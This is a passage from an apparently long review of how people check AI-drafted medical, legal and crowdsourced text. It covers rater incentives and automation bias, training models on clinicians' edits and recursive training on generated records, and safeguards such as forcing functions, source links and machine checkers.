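A rater who earns a fixed sum per item can also save effort by having a language model do the work. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Mechanical Turk $1 to summarise a medical abstract. They expected this to take about four minutes, so a worker who finished in one by using ChatGPT could earn four times as much per hour. They trained a classifier to tell older human summaries from ChatGPT's, and it flagged between 33% and 46% of the 46 new summaries as ChatGPT's, depending on the cutoff. At the stricter cutoff, it flagged none of the five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval for the share flagged at that cutoff ran from 20% to 45%.

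Obstacles reduce workers' use of language models but do not stop it. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), 720 workers on Prolific did a similar task. An estimated 28% used a model when there were no restrictions. The estimate fell to 16% when the researchers asked workers not to use one and either showed the abstract as an image or disabled copying and pasting. Asking workers afterwards was not a reliable check. Of the 31 who showed the clearest signs of using a model, only 11 admitted it.

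The summaries that the classifier flagged preserved 40% of the abstracts' essential keywords, compared with 31% for the others. An employer who rewarded workers for complete summaries could therefore have paid them more for using a model. That may be acceptable to an employer who just needs a good summary, but it is a problem for one who wants an independent human judgement and gets another machine's output instead.

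Xu and Malkin took newer measurements in July and August 2025 with a survey about drones. They flagged participants who copied and pasted in a suspicious pattern or said they had used AI. By this measure, 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk had used a language model. All participants had approval rates above 98%, so a good record did not ensure that workers wrote their own answers. About 41% of those on Mechanical Turk also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean some were working together.

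These estimates depend heavily on the task, the platform and the method of detection. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a study in which 34% of Prolific participants reported using language models for open-ended questions, about four times the share that Xu and Malkin flagged. Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used a model, and their main test would have missed anyone who retyped a model's answers.

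Saving time may not be the main reason people rely on a model. The people Xu and Malkin suspected of using one took a median of 607 seconds on the survey, compared with 372 for everyone else, although the difference was not statistically significant. The suggestions in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* did not make workers faster either, but made them more confident. People may use a model to avoid thinking hard or because they are doing several tasks at once. In either case, an employer who looks only for suspiciously fast work will miss many of these people.

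None of these studies measured how often raters use one model to review another's drafts. This would be hard to detect when a rater only chooses between two answers, because the rater submits no text that could be checked for pasting. If the two models tend to make the same mistakes, the review will add little, even though the employer has paid for a person's judgement.

### A small bonus and the work of correcting

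In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how pay and the effort of correction affect people who review machine suggestions. They paid 2,784 people £1.95 each to check greenhouse gas figures against ten tables from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a figure "according to the AI", which the person marked correct or incorrect. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and knew which were wrong.

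The researchers varied three conditions at random. Half of the participants had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a figure, while the others could reject it without entering one. Half had a chance of a bonus for accuracy. The first three figures were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the rest. The researchers then measured performance on the other seven figures, four of which were wrong.

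Having to enter the right value made people less willing to reject figures. They accepted more of the wrong ones, as the effort model predicts, but they also rejected fewer of the correct ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but the difference disappeared in a regression that accounted for personal characteristics and time spent.

However, this measure of accuracy counts a missed error and a needless objection equally. In a medical note, missing a wrong dose is usually worse than questioning a right one, so equal accuracy could still mean more harm. Reviewers of drafts also usually face the more demanding condition, because a doctor who rejects a sentence has to write a better one.

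The bonus had no clear effect. It paid £0.75 to the most accurate 10% of participants, so the average participant could expect 7.5 pence, or about 4% of their pay. Participants earned that much in roughly 20 seconds of work on the tables. Under the effort model, so small a reward should not improve accuracy much, and the experiment doesn't show whether a larger one would have worked. Beck and colleagues also cite earlier research on crowd workers in which some performance payments raised engagement and others had no effect.

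Participants caught 82% of misspelled or invented figures and about 77% of values from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions. A generous bonus might lead people to recheck a figure, but they would not learn those rules in nine minutes.

Attitudes towards AI predicted performance better than the bonus did. Some participants had completed a survey about AI a week earlier, and those with more favourable views accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate. This is a correlation, so changing someone's attitude might not improve their checking. The experiment also had no group that worked without suggestions, so it cannot show how many of the errors came from automation bias.

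### What doctors and lawyers stand to lose

The $10,000 loss in the salaried reviewer's example equals what the judge in *Jordan* ordered lead counsel to pay. But a professional can also lose clients, a job or a licence. If a traced error cost $1 million in future earnings, careful checking would break even with only a 0.25% chance that an error is traced. The model's result therefore depends heavily on rare, very large losses, and a reviewer has little basis for estimating how likely those are. Malpractice insurance reduces the direct financial loss, but not necessarily the damage to the reviewer's reputation.

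Reviewers get no feedback on most of the errors they miss. Suppose a doctor signs 20 notes a day, with the error and detection rates from the example. If she skims, she misses an error about once every five working days, but someone traces one to her only about once every 100 working days. She has about an 80% chance of skimming for a month without consequences, after which she could reasonably conclude that her quicker review works fine. A rater who skims 40 items a day in the first example, however, fails about two test items every day and learns of it if the employer reports the results.

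When reviewers do get feedback, it may come too late for them to learn much from it. A patient may sue years after the visit, when the doctor no longer remembers how she reviewed the note. Opponents look for errors in legal filings, so the risk of being caught should encourage more checking in a contested lawsuit than in a private contract or a routine medical note.

Liability can also discourage doctors from departing from a machine's advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. When an AI system had recommended standard care, participants judged a doctor who followed the advice more favourably than one who rejected it. When the system had recommended unusual care, rejecting it for standard care gave the doctor no similar protection.

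Radiologists face a related risk. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) found in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* that mock jurors were more likely to hold a radiologist liable for missing an abnormality if an AI system had detected it.

If real jurors reason in the same way, a doctor faces more legal risk from wrongly overruling a machine than from making the same mistake without one. That is a good incentive when the machine is right, but it could also lead a doctor to leave a doubtful sentence in a draft, because a change that turned out to be wrong would be hard to defend. Both studies used invented cases about diagnosis or treatment, without the expert witnesses and deliberation of a real trial, so applying their results to drafted documents is an inference.

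### When pay rewards something else

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Holmström and Milgrom explain why rewarding measurable work can damage work that is hard to measure. Suppose an employee divides limited time between two tasks, and the employer can measure only one. If the employer raises the reward for the measured task, the employee gives up more by working on the other, and so spends less time on it. If the unmeasured task matters enough, the employer may do better by paying a flat salary and relying on the employee's willingness to do both.

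A clinic can easily count visits and signed notes, but it usually cannot count the errors a doctor catches. In the example of the salaried reviewer, each minute was worth $2, and ten minutes of checking saved the reviewer $4, or $0.40 a minute. If the clinic raises its payment per visit so that a minute is worth $3, checking becomes less attractive even though no rule about it has changed. Ten minutes of careful checking then costs $30 and breaks even only when the chance of an error being traced to the reviewer reaches 37.5%.

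A visit target works much like payment per visit. A doctor who must see 20 patients a day has to shorten visits or work in the evening to make time for checking. A doctor on a flat salary also gives up free time to check, but does not lose income by finishing fewer notes.

A lawyer who bills by the hour may be paid for reading the cases a draft cites, while a lawyer on a fixed fee earns nothing extra for it and has less time for other clients. Hourly billing therefore gives a law firm more reason to check a machine draft, but less reason to save time by using one. Clients can weaken the incentive to check by refusing to pay for checks that found nothing. These effects follow from how the fees work, and their size is unknown.

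Medical billing leads clinicians to focus on particular parts of a note. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, an oncologist described listing every detail of a patient's consent "just to be able to bill". Another clinician recorded treatments that were discussed but not chosen, because the time spent discussing them helped justify the charge. A neurosurgeon made sure the history stated how many weeks of physical therapy a patient had tried, because an insurer might otherwise refuse to approve surgery.

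In these cases, the insurer gives the clinician a reason to check for missing information. If the draft leaves out the physical therapy, the clinic may find out when the insurer refuses to cover the operation. But if the draft adds a discussion that never took place, the note may support a higher charge and nobody may complain. Billing could therefore make clinicians better at catching some omissions while giving them little reason to catch some false additions. The interviews do not show how often either happens, since they recorded what clinicians said about their edits and not the errors they missed.

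### Whether accountability leads people to check

*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reports that participants in a simulated flight task made fewer errors of omission and commission when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. This suggests that people can resist automation bias when they expect to answer for their work. What they have to answer for also matters. For example, a hospital that asks doctors to explain late notes but not wrong ones gives them a reason to hurry.

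*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a smaller experiment that also found a benefit from accountability. In it, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students the researchers had made accountable.

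Mosier and colleagues found that holding professional pilots accountable had no significant effect, possibly because pilots already feel responsible for flying safely. Students have no comparable sense of responsibility, so accountability may change their behaviour much more. Doctors and lawyers are like pilots in this respect, so reminding them that they are responsible for what they sign would probably have less effect than the student experiments suggest.

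Accountability can change more than how carefully people check. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, León, Chiou and Wilkins had 40 people manage resources together with an AI agent. The half who expected to have to justify their strategy shared more. People who expect to justify themselves may also put their effort into preparing a defence instead of checking. Hall's (2015) review of accountability research cites studies that linked accountability to wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations. A doctor worried about blame might add warnings and hedges throughout a note, which would look like diligent editing, but leave a wrong dose in place.

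Punishing every missed error can also be unfair, because it is sometimes reasonable to rely on a machine that is usually right. A manager who sees only the bad outcome may blame the reviewer anyway. To avoid blame, the reviewer may start overruling good suggestions, which would create new errors.

### Bulk denials at Cigna

Licensed doctors do not always read each case before signing. The American health insurer Cigna used software called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", to select claims for denial. ProPublica reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) that the company's doctors signed these denials in batches without opening patients' files.

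Patients who sued Cigna in July 2023 allege that it used an algorithm to reject hundreds of thousands of claims without the individual review that California law requires, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Cigna called the suit "baseless" and said that only a small subset of services go through its PxDx system, Hilton reports in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*.

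Judge Drozd let part of the case proceed on 30 March 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that he dismissed the claims for improperly denied benefits but allowed the patients to amend them. He also agreed with Cigna that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment.

On 12 August 2026, the parties agreed in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) to dismiss another plaintiff, leaving two named patients and a possible class of other patients. Later that month, they filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). None of these rulings or filings settles whether the doctors reviewed claims individually.

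If the allegations are true, the effort model offers a plausible explanation. Opening each file would have taken the doctors more time, while a wrong denial would mainly have hurt the patient. If the patient paid the bill instead of appealing, the doctor would have seen no sign of a mistake. But nobody has shown that the doctors reasoned this way, and they may just have followed their employer's procedure.

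The case is also weak evidence of automation bias. Doctors who never opened the files would not have seen any information that contradicted PxDx, and they may have considered their signature a formality. PxDx could also have been right nearly every time, in which case reading each file would have prevented few errors. That would not excuse a company that had ignored a legal duty to review claims individually, but it would mean the bulk sign-offs caused less harm.

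### Raters and professionals compared

Raters and professionals differ only in degree in their incentives to check. Many raters earn an hourly wage, and many doctors earn more when they see more patients. A doctor paid by volume may have less reason to check than a rater paid per item, since both lose income by slowing down but only the rater gets regular test items. Hourly raters who get regular test items have a stronger incentive than either, because checking doesn't reduce their pay and the test items soon reveal carelessness.

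The table compares the two types in their simplest form.

| | Rater paid per item | Professional on a flat salary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of extra checking | Lower hourly earnings | Less free time, or less time for other work |
| Regular checks against known answers | Common, through test items | Rare |
| Feedback on a missed error | Can arrive the same day | May take years or never arrive |
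| Usual cost of a missed error | A rejected item or less future work | Nothing |
| Worst likely outcome | Loss of access to a platform | Loss of a licence or career |
| Effect of better drafts on the incentive to check | None, if the share of test items stays the same | Weaker, because fewer checks prevent a loss |
| Easy way to save effort | Copy a language model's answer | Sign the draft unread |
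| Errors with the weakest incentive | Those unlike the test items | Those that nobody is likely to trace |

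## What happens when reviewers' edits are used to train models

A doctor who corrects a drafted note leaves a record of the model's errors. Developers can train the next version of the model on these records, so an error the doctor misses may spread beyond one patient's file. Researchers have studied parts of this process, but mostly with simulated edits or no edits.

### Why developers want professional edits

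Developers often pay raters to choose the better of two answers or to give a score. An edit shows which sentence in an answer was wrong and how it should have read, which a vote for the other answer doesn't.

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) add in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that developers don't have to pay for edits, because users make them in their ordinary work. They also expect the edits to be of reasonable quality, because people who edit a text need it for themselves, whereas a hired rater may skim. The editors of medical notes and legal briefs are also experts whose time would be expensive to buy.

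The argument about quality is strongest for someone correcting their own email. It is weaker for a doctor, who needs a signed note but doesn't bear most of the harm if the note is wrong, because that falls on the patient.

### From an edited draft to a training example

The developer stores the model's input (such as the transcript of a visit), the draft and the signed text. Suppose the patient mentions a two-week cough, the draft has "two months" and the doctor corrects it. Misra and colleagues describe three ways to learn from this record.

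The simplest way to train a model on reviewers' edits is imitation. The developer gives the model the transcript and adjusts the model to make the signed note more probable. This method does not use the draft.

The developer can also treat the two texts as a preference pair, with the signed note as the better one. A common method, direct preference optimization, adjusts the model to raise this score:

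score = β × [log(*p*(signed) / *p*₀(signed)) − log(*p*(draft) / *p*₀(draft))]

Here *p* is the probability the model in training gives to a text, *p*₀ is the probability the original model gave it, and β is a constant. The score rises as the probability of the text with "two weeks" increases relative to the one with "two months". If the doctor changed nothing, the two texts are identical and the score is always zero, so the model learns nothing from that note.

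Finally, the developer can measure how much the doctor changed and treat that amount as a penalty. A second model learns to predict the penalty, and the drafting model learns to write text that needs little editing. An unedited draft gets a penalty of zero, the best possible result.

### What automation bias does to the data

Suppose a set of drafts contains 100 false sentences, and doctors correct 40 of them. The other 60 enter the training data looking exactly like sentences that a doctor checked and approved.

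Under imitation, the model learns to write all 60 uncorrected errors. Penalizing the model for each edit can be worse still, because an unedited draft gets a perfect score even if the doctor missed a false sentence, while a true sentence that the doctor rewords for style counts as a fault. Preference pairs do less damage because an uncorrected sentence appears in both the draft and the edited version, so its effect largely cancels. The 40 corrections still teach the model to avoid the errors the doctor caught, but the pairs don't teach it to avoid those that nobody noticed.

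In their theoretical results, Misra and colleagues assume that a user has some chance of turning any draft into the best possible response. This assumption fails for a reviewer who never notices a certain kind of error. The paper's experiments used simulated users with hidden preferences, so they do not show how well the methods work when reviewers miss errors.

Training on imperfectly reviewed notes can still improve a model. The drafts had 100 false sentences and the signed notes had 60, so a model that reproduced the signed notes' error rate would make fewer errors than the model that wrote the drafts. But the remaining errors would be the ones reviewers find hardest to catch.

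In an invented example, doctors review draft notes containing 100 errors, 50 obvious and 50 subtle. They catch 70% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, 40 in total. Each new model trained on the signed notes then repeats the errors they missed.

| Round | Obvious errors in drafts | Subtle errors in drafts | Errors corrected | Detection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 40% |
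| 2 | 15 | 45 | 15 | 25% |
| 3 | 5 | 41 | 7 | 16% |

The doctors are just as careful in the third round as in the first, but their detection rate has fallen from 40% to 16% because the remaining errors are harder to spot. A hospital could easily mistake this for automation complacency. If the doctors also became less careful as drafts improved, even more errors would enter the next round. And if their acceptance thresholds changed over the years, the developer would be training on inconsistent verdicts.

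Uncorrected errors also make a model look more accurate in tests than it is. Suppose the drafts contain 1,000 sentences, 100 of them are false, and reviewers correct 40 of those. The model's true accuracy is 90%, but a developer who uses the signed notes as the answer key will count only 40 errors and report 96%.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* found this kind of inflation in an experiment with crowd workers. The researchers accepted a label for a passage when at least three of five workers chose it. Models scored significantly better against labels from workers who had seen a model's suggestions than against labels from unaided workers. Both groups failed simple comprehension questions at about the same rate, so misunderstanding the task probably doesn't explain the result. But passages often had several plausible labels, so a worker who adopted a suggestion was not necessarily wrong.

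Developers can avoid treating unedited text as approved by asking reviewers to mark what they like and dislike. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues had annotators mark the passages they liked and disliked and explain why. A model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and each step produced a preference pair. Training on these pairs worked better than training on rankings of whole answers. But an annotator can like a false sentence without checking it, and a doctor who had to mark every passage would lose much of the time the draft saved.

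### When a correct edit teaches a model to invent

Good corrections can also cause problems in training if they are ungrounded, meaning that they add information missing from the model's input. Suppose a doctor adds a potassium result that arrived after the model wrote the draft. The edit improves the note, but a model trained to imitate the edited note learns to report potassium results that its input doesn't contain.

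Jeong and colleagues studied the problem using records from an ambient scribe. All six researchers had ties to Abridge, which sells ambient scribe software, and the two lead researchers did the work as interns there. Abridge has a commercial interest in making clinicians' edits usable for training, and the records are private, so outsiders cannot check them.

Their estimate that more than 45% of edited notes contain an ungrounded edit is also rough. It covers the assessment and plan sections of notes from 30,000 encounters. A language model flagged 57% of the notes, and one of the researchers reviewed a sample of 20 and confirmed 80%, which gives 0.57 × 0.80 = 45.6%. With a sample that small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 33% to 52%. The calculation also leaves out ungrounded edits the model missed.

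Jeong and colleagues classify edits by three distinctions:

| Distinction | Example of the former | Example of the latter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinical or non-clinical | Changing "antibiotics" to "vancomycin" | Turning a paragraph into bullet points |
| Grounded or ungrounded | Adding a diagnosis found in earlier notes | Adding a result the model never received |
| Global or personal | Correcting an error most doctors would correct | Reordering problems to suit one doctor |

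Clinical edits can correct a false statement, add something missing, cut unnecessary detail, make a statement more specific or change how certain it sounds.

No public collection of clinicians' edits to such drafts exists, so Jeong and colleagues simulated one from MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records. Three small open models drafted the part of the discharge summary that describes the hospital stay, using earlier notes from up to 5,821 admissions. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the content and style of the summary the patient's clinician had written. Nurse practitioners examined 25 of these edits and judged them all reasonable.

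The researchers trained each model to imitate the edited summaries. They also trained it on a filtered version, in which GPT-5.5 had identified the ungrounded edits and restored the draft's wording. The table shows results for two of the models. Overlap measures, from 0 to 1, how well the medical terms match those in the clinician's summary.

| Model | Training | Overlap with clinician's summary | Claims supported by earlier notes |
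| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma | None | 0.23 | 86.4% |
| Gemma | All edits | 0.36 | 79.9% |
| Gemma | Grounded edits only | 0.36 | 87.6% |
| Qwen | None | 0.25 | 90.0% |
| Qwen | All edits | 0.38 | 75.3% |
| Qwen | Grounded edits only | 0.37 | 88.0% |

Training on all edits made the summaries more like a clinician's but less faithful to the record. For Qwen, the share of unsupported claims rose from 10% to about 25%. Filtering the edits kept nearly all the gain in overlap with clinicians' summaries and removed most or all of the loss of faithfulness. Overlap was still slightly higher with the unfiltered data for both models, so a developer who looked only at overlap would have chosen that data.

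Nurse practitioners who compared summaries for ten admissions broadly agreed. They found the summaries from models trained on all edits less faithful than the untrained models' in eight cases, and those from models trained on filtered edits less faithful in one.

An imperfect filter can still help. GPT-5.5 agreed with clinicians on whether an edit was grounded in only 75% to 80% of the cases checked. When the researchers removed only half of the edits it had flagged, 81.1% of Qwen's claims had support, about midway between the results with no filtering and full filtering. Removing personal edits as well gave mixed results, perhaps because GPT-5.5 matched the experts' judgement of what was personal in only 13 of 25 cases.

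### Why the filter misses errors nobody edited

The filter examines only the differences between the draft and the edited text, so it cannot detect a false sentence that the doctor leaves unchanged. In the example with 100 false sentences, it would remove none of the 60 that doctors missed. It also would not detect that a CT scan is missing from both versions.

The filter could restore some of the 40 errors that doctors corrected. Suppose a draft contains a made-up prescription for aspirin, and the doctor replaces it with heparin, which the patient received but the earlier notes don't mention. The filter may classify the correction as ungrounded and put the aspirin back.

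The simulation does not show how much damage missed errors do. GPT-5.5 systematically corrected statements that conflicted with the clinician's summary, which a tired doctor might not do. It was also told to keep most of the specific details that appeared only in the draft, and it did not see the earlier notes. An invented detail could therefore survive if the clinician's summary didn't contradict it, but the researchers did not measure this separately.

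Developers could look for missed errors by checking every sentence of the signed text, including those nobody changed, against the model's input. Jeong and colleagues used automated checks of this kind to score whole summaries. Such a check could catch an invented prescription, but not a false statement copied from an earlier note. Finding omissions would require a separate search of the record for important facts that the summary lacks.

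### Training repeatedly on generated records

He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, tested what happens when nobody corrects the training text. They trained a model on real medical documents and had it write new ones. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model only on those new documents, and repeated the process for four generations.

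With GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and 216,307 radiology reports, the vocabulary shrank from 12,078 words to about 200. By the fourth generation, the sampled reports no longer mentioned masses, nodules or fractures. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, failed differently on notes about glaucoma patients. Its vocabulary more than tripled, so a developer who measured only the variety of words would have thought the model was improving. But much of the increase was irrelevant words, and terms for types of glaucoma became 78.5% less frequent.

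Access to real patient data did not prevent the decline. Another model was given real chest X-rays in every generation but was trained on the previous generation's reports. The share of its reports that wrongly stated that there were no acute findings rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. Invented content stayed at about 20%, so the decline came mainly from omissions.

He and colleagues also asked two physicians to edit 100 discharge summaries until the text was clinically acceptable. The summaries covered 25 patients in each of four model generations, and the physicians did not know which generation had produced each one. They changed 56.8% of the text in the first generation, which had learned from real summaries, and 65.4% in the second. In the third and fourth, they changed 87.6% on average and kept less than 22% of the generated text.

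### Whether human review slows the decline

He and colleagues used the physicians' edits to measure the decline but not to train the models, so the edits could not slow it. The study therefore doesn't show what would have happened if each generation had learned from corrected summaries.

He and colleagues argue that human review fails in practice because busy clinicians miss unsafe text when it is fluent. That may be true, but the physicians in their study rewrote more as the summaries got worse, which suggests that they noticed the decline. They were working in a study rather than in routine practice, and nobody counted the errors that remained after their edits.

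The closest evidence comes from mixing real reports into the training data. After four generations without real reports, GPT-2's perplexity on real text (how badly it predicts that text) was 211.5, about 39 times its starting value. When a quarter of the reports were real, it was 8.2. But vocabulary did not recover. It was 43 words with a quarter real reports and 62 with none. Increasing the amount of generated text severalfold made perplexity worse.

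An edited note differs from a mixture of real and generated reports. In the Davis pilot, physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words in their notes. If those changes added a fracture that the draft had missed, they could matter far more than their length suggests, but stylistic changes might do little to slow the decline.

A simple model shows why even imperfect review should help. Suppose each new version repeats the errors left in the signed notes and adds some of its own:

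errors in next drafts = errors in current drafts × (1 − detection rate) + new errors

If each round of training adds 20 errors per 1,000 drafts and doctors catch 40% of the errors, the total settles at 20 / 0.40 = 50 per 1,000. If they catch 20%, it settles at 100, and if they catch none, it grows by 20 every round. Review can therefore limit the build-up only of errors that doctors sometimes notice. Omissions are a particular concern because they drove the decline in the X-ray reports and are probably harder for reviewers to catch.

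Researchers could test this by training one series of models on raw drafts, a second on notes that doctors had reviewed in the ordinary way, and a third on notes that someone had also checked against the source. If the second series accumulated fewer errors than the first, ordinary review would have slowed the decline. The difference in errors between the second and third series would show how much harm came from errors the doctors missed.

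## Which safeguards make review more effective

Hospitals, law firms and courts can try to reduce missed errors by changing what reviewers see, what they must do before signing, or who checks their work. There is little direct evidence that any of these safeguards makes doctors or lawyers correct more errors in drafted documents, because most of the evidence comes from related tasks.

| Safeguard | Closest test with professionals and generated text | Tests elsewhere |
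| --- | --- | --- |
| Judging before seeing the draft | Physicians who saw a generated explanation before judging a case | Online workers choosing ingredients; AI-assisted writing |
| Links to sources | Clinicians rated ease of use; physicians answered questions from summaries | None found |
| Marking of uncertain passages | Physicians with colour-coded ratings of diagnostic advice | Online workers with a confidence message |
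| Checklists | None found | None found for drafts |
| Second reader | None found | Dictated notes; laboratory searches |
| Machine checkers | Comparison with physicians' findings on real drafts | People answering hard questions with AI help |
| Planted errors with feedback | None found | Students searching for letters |
| Random audits | None found | None found |

A safeguard also has to take less time than the draft saves. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a pilot trial at Kyoto University Hospital, physicians finished discharge summaries about 59 seconds faster when they edited a draft than when they wrote from scratch. The difference was not statistically significant, and for referrals, editing a draft took longer. A safeguard that adds two minutes per summary could easily make editing a draft slower than writing from scratch.

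### Judging before reading the draft

If a doctor decides whether a patient needs to come in today and only then opens the drafted reply, the doctor has an answer to compare with the draft. Designers call a step like this a cognitive forcing function because it makes people think before they can continue.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested "forcing" designs on 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. The forcing designs made others answer first, wait 30 seconds or click to see the suggestion.

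| | Correct when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Correct on all questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 49% | – | 42% |
| Immediate suggestion | 8% | 64% | 56% |
| Forcing designs | 27% | 48% | 57% |

Forcing helped people resist wrong suggestions, but they still did much worse on those questions than people without the AI. Their overall accuracy was almost the same as with immediate suggestions, which implies that they did slightly worse when the AI was right. That may still be a good tradeoff for medical documents.

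The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than waiting. When the AI was wrong, people also tended to do worse with the designs they liked and trusted more. A hospital that chose its software by satisfaction surveys might reject the more effective design.

An experiment on AI-assisted writing comes closer to document review. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review a model's plan for a piece of writing before they saw its draft. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding mental effort. But participants found it more helpful to be asked what would happen if a step changed. Asking both kinds of question may have been no better than asking one kind, or even worse.

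Asking doctors to write a whole note first would remove the reason for having a draft. Writing a one-line judgement takes less time, but it helps them catch errors only on the point it covers. A doctor who has decided that the patient must come in will probably notice a draft that advises waiting, but may still miss a wrong dose. If the question appears with every draft, reviewers may type anything to get past it, as Bainbridge's plant operators could with their logs.

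### Links from each sentence to its source

Links to the source text make checking faster by taking the reviewer to the evidence. *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) describes a system in which clicking a sentence in a summary opens the original note at the best-matching sentence. The 46 clinicians and trainees who tried it rated its usability 86 out of 100 on average. The study did not measure whether they caught errors, and some of the researchers work for the vendor.

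The software chooses each link by converting sentences into lists of numbers and finding the closest match. It classes a match as "verified" if the similarity score is at least 0.70, but a sentence can resemble another without supporting it. For example, "The scan showed a fracture" resembles "The scan showed no fracture", so software of this kind could class a reversed finding as verified. A reviewer would have to read the linked sentence to notice the error.

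Reviewers may not look at the source even when they can. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) asked eight physicians questions about patients with heart failure. The physicians sometimes had only the medical record and sometimes also had a generated summary that listed its source notes. When they had the summary, they answered 69.5% of questions from it alone. They answered 86.7% of questions correctly with the summary and 88.1% without it, and took 9.5 minutes per patient with it instead of 10.3. Neither difference was significant.

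The physicians' reliance on the summaries was reasonable, since it did not noticeably reduce their accuracy. But the researchers had not planted errors, so the experiment cannot show how often the physicians would have caught one by checking a source.

Links from the draft to the source do little about omissions, because a missing fact has no sentence in the draft to link from. Software could also highlight passages in the source that no sentence in the draft uses. A doctor could then skim the unused parts of a visit transcript for anything the AI scribe left out, such as a CT scan. This would take longer, because the highlights would also include the many parts of the conversation that don't belong in the note.

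### Marking uncertain passages

Reviewers can use marks on a draft to decide where to spend limited time. The best evidence comes from the trial in which physicians trained in AI scored higher when they saw colour-coded ratings of a model's advice. They also saw the model's general accuracy, so the trial does not isolate the effect of the ratings. In Buçinca's experiment, a message giving the AI's confidence when it was uncertain worked no better than an explanation alone.

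Marks can also draw attention away from errors elsewhere. Suppose a set of drafts contains 100 errors and reviewers catch 40 without marks. With marks, they catch 90% of the errors in marked passages but only 20% of the others. If the marks cover 60 of the errors, reviewers catch 62 in total. If the marks cover only 20, reviewers catch 34, fewer than without marks. Taib's radiologists missed more cancers when their tool did not mark them, which suggests that this risk is real.

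Before a hospital uses marks to flag possible errors in drafts, it should find out what share of serious errors they cover. A mark on a rare drug name that the model has low confidence in may be less useful than one on a common dose that the model gets wrong with high confidence.

### Checklists that name what to look up

An instruction such as "Compare each dose with the medication list" tells the reviewer which fact to check and which source to use, while "Review the draft for accuracy" leaves the reviewer to decide what needs checking. A lawyer's checklist can be just as specific, with steps for each citation from opening the case to checking that it is still good law.

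Checklists are most promising where errors follow a pattern. In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, models summarised reports on the removal of blood clots from the brain. About 75% of the content they invented concerned which vessel doctors had reopened or which side it was on. Two checklist items would direct reviewers to these errors. *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* found other recurring errors, in which models presented old conditions as new complaints or assigned an earlier test result to the current visit. Reviewers could look for both by checking dates.

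These studies show what to put on a list, but not whether reviewers who use one catch more errors. Looking things up can also be slow. *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews* reports that people spent 10 to 60 minutes per review evaluating and fact-checking models' answers. Checking a dose should take much less time, but reading a legal case can take longer than drafting the sentence that relies on it.

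Reviewers can tick a box on a checklist without looking anything up. Judge Wingate's rule that staff attach a printed copy of every cited case makes this harder, because someone must at least find each case. A checklist can also become outdated when a new model makes different errors, and reviewers may pay less attention to anything that isn't on it.

### A second human reader

A second reader can catch what the first missed, if the two do not simply rely on each other. The strongest evidence from professional documents is Zhou's study of dictated notes, in which transcriptionists removed most of the clinically significant errors before physicians reviewed the text. However, they were correcting speech recognition output rather than a model's fluent prose. In laboratory experiments, pairing searchers reduced the tendency to miss rare targets in one study but not in another, according to *Reducing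 the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

In *Jordan*, each lawyer could assume that someone else had checked the cases, which shows how a second reader can fail. To avoid this, an office can assign each check to a named person and have the second reader start from the sources, without seeing the first reader's comments. A second review takes another professional's time, so it makes most sense for documents where a missed error could do serious harm.

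### Machine checkers

A machine checker reads a draft and flags possible errors before or during human review. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested two versions on AI-drafted replies to patients at Stanford Health Care. Each version used a language model to decide whether a draft contained an error, then classify any error with one or more of 59 codes. Both received the patient's message, the draft and details from the medical record. One also received up to five similar past messages, with the replies clinicians sent.

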